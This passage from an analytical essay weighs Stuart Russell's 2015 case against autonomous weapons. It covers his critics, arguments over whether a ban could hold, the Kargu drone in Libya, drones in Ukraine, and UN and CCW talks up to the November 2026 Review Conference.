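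The January article also corrects the letter's best-known comparison, between autonomous weapons and Kalashnikovs. Someone who read only the letter might have expected a familiar danger, another cheap gun. Kalashnikovs are a good model for how a weapon spreads because they are cheap and easy to find. But a million of them kill on a large scale only if a million soldiers carry them, and Russell now wrote that such an army takes "essentially a whole nation-state" to support. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people.

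His explanation of scalability was less careful. He defined a scalable system as one whose impact grows "just by having lots more of it", but his example was nuclear bombs going from tons to kilotons to megatons, which is an increase in size rather than number. In 2022 he wrote instead that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are scalable. That version fits his argument better, since his worry was that an attacker could choose any number of victims.

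### Whether a ban could hold

Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, answered the letter within days in *We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why*. In a passage reprinted in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, he argued that companies would keep improving quadcopters because everybody wants delivery drones, and that longer flights, heavier loads and more autonomy would be useful to armies too. He argued that small commercial drones might already be as good as military ones and much cheaper, and that no treaty would stop people from arming them.

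The letter's signatories had practically conceded his premise. They feared these weapons because building them requires no rare materials, which also makes a ban difficult to enforce. A treaty could still be useful if it aimed to prevent mass production. A hobbyist could strap explosives to a quadcopter whatever governments agree to, but a million armed quadcopters require factories and a large supply of explosives, which are harder to hide.

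Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, also thought UN bans were of little use. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Walsh replied in The Conversation with *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. He wrote that bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers had worked, and that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions had made those weapons shameful enough to limit their use, even though some states broke the treaties or refused to join. He also argued that it would not be too late for a ban if some autonomous weapons already existed. China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before that ban took effect, and states had destroyed 46 million landmines since the treaty against them.

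This is a good answer to the claim that bans never work, but a weaker answer to Ackerman, because blinding lasers and landmines did not depend on technology that a consumer industry was improving every year. Chemical weapons are the closest precedent, since factories use some of the same ingredients for ordinary products. Russell drew on that experience in January 2016, when he wrote that a treaty would need transparency and cooperation from industry. He admitted that verification was one of the harder problems, but did not explain how an inspector would tell an ordinary delivery drone from one that needed only a software update to become a weapon.

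Sam Wallace, on the website KurzweilAI in August 2015, called the ban dangerous as well as unrealistic. He argued that rival states would continue in secret and terrorists would ignore it, leaving the states that obeyed less safe. A 2017 commentary in The Cipher Brief raised a similar worry, that a ban could prevent law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh wrote joint replies to both Ackerman and Wallace. Walsh made the main point in his answer to Galliott, that critics of the ban had not said where they thought an unchecked arms race would end. He was mostly right, but a bad end to the race is a reason to want a treaty that works, and Wallace doubted that the proposed ban would. The letter met part of his objection by exempting defensive weapons, so a state could keep guns that shoot down drones. But it didn't address what a state could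 do if a rival cheated on a large scale, which is a serious gap without reliable inspections.

Walsh also overstated the support for a ban. He said its supporters included the ambassadors of Germany and Japan, the ICRC and, "for the time being", the US Department of Defense. None of the four had called for a ban in April, and the US delegation had said that its directive did not prohibit LAWS. Ganascia and colleagues made a similar mistake when they called the letter redundant, arguing that the directive was already a ten-year moratorium.

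### Whether robots could fight more ethically

Ackerman's other argument was that armed robots might kill fewer people by mistake than soldiers do. In passages quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, he compared them to self-driving cars, which are worth having if they are even 5 per cent safer than a human driver. A robot could check whether a person has a weapon, whether it is pointed at the robot and whether it has been fired. If robots could reduce casualties, he asked, wouldn't there be a duty to develop them? Ronald Arkin had argued much the same in Geneva in 2014. He did so again in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, which reused parts of an article he had published in July 2013.

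The dictators and warlords in the letter kill the people they mean to kill, so the signatories were not assuming, as Ackerman thought, that robots would cause more unintended deaths than soldiers. Russell gave his fullest answer in the January article. He argued there, as he did again in 2022, that armies would not use the new weapons just as they had used the old ones, any more than they fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. He also thought it inconsistent to claim that trained soldiers from law-abiding countries break the rules so often that robots would do better, yet trust dictators and terrorists to program robots that follow those rules.

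That reply refutes the view that ethical programming would make the weapons safe in general, but not the narrower claim that a careful army could use them to spare civilians. Vice's writer answered that claim better, arguing that software able to tell civilians from combatants could advise a human soldier, who would still decide whether to fire. An army would then get much of the benefit without handing over the decision, except when the enemy has cut communications or there is no time to ask the soldier.

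### Whether "offensive" can be defined

Russell's definition in Nature called autonomous weapons lethal when their targets include humans, and did not use the word "offensive". The letter dropped "lethal" and limited the ban to offensive weapons. In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, published in The Conversation, a critic who had refused to sign suggested that this was because many governments had spent billions on defences such as Patriot and Phalanx and would never agree to give them up. Chansoria (2015), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, added Germany's Mantis and Israel's Iron Dome to the systems that the ban would not cover. She preferred rules limiting how lethal autonomous weapons could be, partly because she thought future ones might protect civilians from terrorists.

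Walsh accepted the exemption and told Galliott that the signatories had nothing against defensive weapons. Yet his example of a robot that can kill without human intervention was the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North. Russell told NPR that it could shoot a person two miles away and that it had two modes, one in which a human must approve each shot and one in which it fires by itself. A gun that guards a border is defensive in the ordinary sense, so the ban might not cover the weapon Walsh used to show that the danger was real.

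The critics were right about the word "offensive", and the 2015 replies did not fix the problem. The word describes how someone uses a weapon, and the same armed quadcopter can guard a base or clear a street, so an inspector could not find the difference in the hardware. Russell's earlier test, whether the targets include people, separates Phalanx from the sentry gun, as most people would want. The test has problems with weapons like the Harop, which dives on a radar and may kill the radar's crew, but it depends on something the designers have to decide.

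Ganascia and colleagues also thought the underlying idea of an autonomous weapon was confused. They noted that the letter had shortened the Pentagon's definition, which covers weapons that need no *further* intervention after a human activates them. Without "further", a strict reader could say that no weapon qualifies, since somebody always switches it on, but this is easy to fix. Their stronger point was that whether a quadcopter can hunt people by "criteria" depends on the criteria. Detecting movement requires no AI, but distinguishing a child soldier from a child playing at war may be impossible from a photograph, even for a human. The letter gave no examples, so "years, not decades" covered both easy and very hard cases.

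They were less convincing about the arms race. They argued that if only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, the weapons cannot become as common as Kalashnikovs. But, as they partly admitted, a weapon that was expensive to invent can be copied cheaply, especially when most of the invention is software. They also doubted that people who commit atrocities care about precision. Some do not, but someone who wants to kill one ethnic group in a city and keep the other inhabitants alive would.

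### The duty to take a position

The letter compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against them. Ganascia and colleagues objected that German and French chemists had developed poison gases in the First World War, and that revulsion at their use led to the ban. Their history is fair, but the letter claimed only that scientists had broadly supported the agreements. By 2022 Russell had found a closer precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass killing, and in 1969 his successor, Nixon, renounced them. Those scientists, like Russell, argued from national security, and they spoke before anyone had used modern biological weapons in a major war.

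The letter also appealed to the field's self-interest, warning that if some researchers built weapons, the public might turn against AI and lose its benefits. The critic in The Conversation replied that military work could hardly tarnish AI, since Alan Turing had worked in signals intelligence at Bletchley Park during the war. He wanted researchers to study the laws of war and find out which of a soldier's duties a machine could perform. Arkin, in *The Case for Banning Killer Robots* in Communications of the ACM, likewise asked whether scientists did not have a responsibility to use technology to reduce the killing of civilians.

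Both men were, in a sense, doing what Russell had asked for in Nature, because an expert who has studied the question and opposes a ban has still met the duty to take a position. Russell's remark that doing nothing is a vote for development is persuasive against silence, because governments were funding the research whether or not scientists discussed it. But it does not show whether scientists should support a ban. For that he needed the endpoint argument, and the letter included only a few sentences of it.

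## How the warning has fared, 2015 to November 2026

In 2015 Russell forecast that armies could have autonomous weapons within years, and that an arms race in them would end in cheap mass killing. By November 2026 weapons that choose their own targets were in use on the battlefield, though nobody had confirmed a case of one aimed directly at people. No mass attack of the kind he described was on record, and states were still discussing what sort of agreement to write.

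### The Kargu drone in Libya

The best evidence Russell offers that such weapons are feasible is the Kargu, a drone that a government-affiliated Turkish manufacturer revealed in 2017, two years after his talk in Geneva. In his 2022 essay, Russell described the current version, the Kargu-2, as a multicopter the size of a dinner plate that flies at 90 miles an hour and carries 3 pounds of explosives. He added that, according to a 2021 UN report, Kargus in Libya had autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020.

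Russell added the word "autonomously" outside his quotation marks. In the sentence he quoted, the UN panel named ordinary combat drones alongside the Kargu-2, and "remotely" fits a piloted aircraft at least as well as an autonomous one. But the panel went on to call the Kargu-2 and similar weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems. In a passage quoted in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, it wrote that their users had "programmed" them to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". That passage describes what the weapons could do, but doesn't establish whether a Kargu ever picked out a person by itself or whether anyone died as a result.

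The Libyan case is better evidence of how the weapons spread. A drone with an autonomous mode reached Libya's civil war within three years of its unveiling, despite a complete UN arms embargo on the country.

Russell also argued that attacking fighters in full retreat broke the rule of military necessity. This is doubtful, because soldiers who are retreating but have not surrendered generally remain lawful targets, whatever weapon is used. The Kargu also does not show that very small weapons work. It carries three pounds (about 1,360 grams) of explosive, some 450 times the three grams that Russell thought enough to kill a person at close range.

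### Autonomous weapons in current wars

Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters in August 2026 that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". Yet Larson (2026), whose AFP report *World must rein in autonomous weapons* quotes him, also wrote that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. Both statements can be true if the weapons in use target objects, as the Harop does when it dives on a radar. Activists cited in an Associated Press story, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), said that armies had deployed drones able to strike independently, but only in a few instances.

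The Red Cross and the activists want new law, and a confirmed case of an autonomous weapon attacking people would help them get it, so their caution about claiming one is some evidence that none has occurred. Still, such a case would be hard to confirm. Under the usual definition, a drone is a LAWS if its software searches an area and picks the target itself, but not if an operator picks the target on a screen and the software only steers the drone over the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link. The two drones may have the same airframe and camera and leave the same wreckage. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the drone's records or the word of the army that launched it, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that there has been none.

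Russell expected armies to turn to autonomy so that they could use drones in very large numbers. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he said that anyone using a few dozen small drones might as well have people fly them, and that human pilots would do it better for now. He said that only someone who wanted to use tens of thousands of them would have to do without pilots.

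The war in Ukraine has complicated Russell's point about the shortage of pilots. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that his country could make four million drones a year, and pilots have flown most of the small attack drones there. One pilot can fly hundreds of drones during a war, one after another, so a shortage of pilots limits how many drones can attack at once. That limit matters a great deal for a surprise attack on a city but much less along a front line. In Ukraine, jamming has probably been a stronger reason to automate drones than a lack of pilots.

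"Years, not decades" was thus a good forecast for weapons that can find a vehicle or a radar. The longer estimates of 20 to 30 years were mostly about weapons that can tell a fighter from a civilian in a crowded street, which nobody has yet shown.

### *Slaughterbots* and the Russian ambassador

In November 2017 Russell took a short film, *Slaughterbots*, to the CCW. In the film, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized quadcopter that recognises faces and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use such drones against the US Congress and against university students in several countries. Russell had written a one-page outline, but he said little of it survived. The Future of Life Institute paid for the production. The drone is entirely computer-generated.

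Russell told Crowder that he wanted a film because his explanations were not getting through. A very senior official at the US Defense Department had assured him "with a straight face" that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent software in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried about the weapons' scalability.

According to Russell, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction and said that such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". He was wrong if he meant any autonomous drone, because the Kargu was already on display. But he may have meant swarms of palm-sized killer drones like those in the film. Nine years later, no army is known to have fielded such a swarm, and his earliest date, 2042, is still 16 years away.

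Russell thought a few months would be enough to build a single quadcopter that could fly into a building, find a particular person by their face and hand them a rose. He guessed that a government could develop a miniature, armed, mass-produced version in less than two years if it put in the kind of effort that went into the Manhattan Project.

### Whether anyone wants a swarm

Paul Scharre, who had been on the 2015 panel with Russell, addressed this point in IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. He saw no sign that governments were mass-producing small drones to kill civilians, and he expected countermeasures to blunt an attack. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues published a reply in the same magazine the following month.

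Russell had already explained to Crowder why he had little faith in countermeasures. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time if it stayed on the target long enough, but he doubted it would stop a large swarm. Designers could shield drones against electromagnetic pulses. Defenders could send up their own swarms, but they would have to keep them ready nearly everywhere someone might attack. He added that he knew nothing about classified defences.

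The fighting in Ukraine has since supported part of each man's argument. Both armies have found defences against small drones, including jamming, nets and interceptor drones, as Scharre would have expected. But jamming the operator's link does not affect a drone that has no operator, and nets and interceptors protect a road or a base more easily than a whole city.

Drone prices and the number of drones flown together remain far from the figures Russell gave. Small piloted attack drones in Ukraine have cost a few hundred dollars each, compared with the $10 he thought an arms race might eventually reach. Russell wrote in 2022 that companies routinely staged aerobatic displays with more than 3,000 quadcopters, but his figure of a million is over 300 times as many. Display drones also fly rehearsed paths in open air and are not under fire.

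Russell never said when mass killing would happen, so its absence does not refute him, though it does favour Scharre's view of demand. Governments have learned to build small attack drones in enormous numbers and have used them mainly to fight other armies, under human control. Expecting that to continue means relying on the restraint of every government that has the factories, which Russell was unwilling to do. His comparison with chemical weapons is fair. He told Crowder that they are easy to make, but that the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market.

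### A ban on small weapons only

By 2017 Russell had come to think a full ban within a decade was less likely than not. He suggested that a partial ban on antipersonnel weapons might be possible. Such a treaty could allow autonomy in submarines and air combat, where he saw less danger of mass killing.

The idea became more specific in late 2019, when Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. After a debate that seemed to make no progress, the group considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. It came about after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body and Russian diplomats feared an arms race. Russell wrote that the ban still holds, at least approximately.

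A size limit is attractive because inspectors can weigh a drone, but they cannot tell from its hardware whether it is "offensive". It also fits Russell's argument, since the million weapons in his shipping container have to be tiny. But the limit would have to be much higher than the 400 grams set in 1868. A million drones of that weight would weigh 400 tonnes and fill about fifteen containers, which a state could easily manage. At 10 kilograms each, they would fill more than 350 containers. But a 10-kilogram limit would affect many ordinary military drones, giving the major powers less reason to agree.

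Russell himself objected that states banning only the small weapons would in practice accept that machines may decide whom to kill. He also argued that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit and that a black market would probably appear. He thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple. He concluded that a size limit would be "better than nothing" but far from ideal.

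The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a different partial ban. It wrote in a June 2026 paper that it did not aim to ban all autonomous weapons, only to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones. Gisel named two kinds of weapons, those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. This ban has no size threshold, so it would cover a large drone programmed to hunt people as well as a tiny one. However, compliance would be harder to check than with a weight limit, because a drone that attacks vehicles may need only different software to attack people.

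### The talks from 2016 to 2026

After a third informal meeting in 2016, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over the talks and first met in November 2017. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, supported a ban. France and Germany proposed a political declaration on human control instead, with little success. Russell considered everyone's agreement to continue the talks a small victory. When Crowder asked which countries were most likely to obstruct the process, Russell named Russia.

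The talks failed in 2021. By Russell's account, 30 countries supported a treaty by then, but the United States and Russia had together blocked any discussion of a binding one, and the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct. In 2022 he predicted that the diplomacy would "inevitably" move to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote. The Assembly adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 after a body that required consensus could not agree on it.

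On 1 November 2023 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The ICRC counted 164 states in favour. The full Assembly passed another resolution in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations listed Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents. The Assembly passed a third on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026 the First Committee approved a fourth with the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

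None of these votes began treaty negotiations. In the 2025 resolution, states asked the CCW to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, which returned the matter to a body where a single country can block agreement.

That resolution also contains some of Russell's concerns. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which reports the earlier committee vote, quotes the resolution's warnings about an emerging arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and weapons reaching "non-State actors". But Pakistan had warned the CCW of a robotic arms race in 2014, a year before Russell spoke, so the overlap doesn't prove that he influenced the resolution.

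Meanwhile, in 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and from 2024 its Dutch chair developed a draft that delegates called the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Support for the Assembly's resolutions had hardly changed over these years, but more states were prepared to negotiate inside the CCW.

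On 5 September 2026 the GGE agreed on a text that defined the weapons, AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). States had been arguing over a definition since 2014, so this was progress. But Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, considered the GGE's report heavily watered down.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Most European governments that had taken a public position wanted binding rules. France, Germany, Italy and Ireland belonged to a coalition of 50 states that called in October for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain did not join the call. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. The United States preferred to let each state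 set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, gives these positions, based on reporting by The Guardian.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was a clear majority, but the conference needed every state to agree.

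Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text was cut back on the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding agreement, and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

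The final mandate gives states until 2028 to draw up, by consensus, an instrument whose legal force is undecided. Løvold and activists quoted by the Associated Press held the United States and Russia jointly responsible, but his account of the last hours describes only Russian objections. The American role is clearest earlier, when the US opposed a timetable and, according to Løvold, chipped away at the draft. In 2015 the US delegation had called it premature to determine where the talks should lead, and eleven years later states had still not agreed on this.

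Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's assessment was more accurate, because Russia or the United States can still block a protocol based on the experts' work in 2028.

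Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. They have the votes to do so in the General Assembly, or they could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did over landmines. Such a treaty might still stigmatise the weapons, but if Russia and the United States stayed out, it would not bind two of the governments best able to start the arms race Russell warned about.
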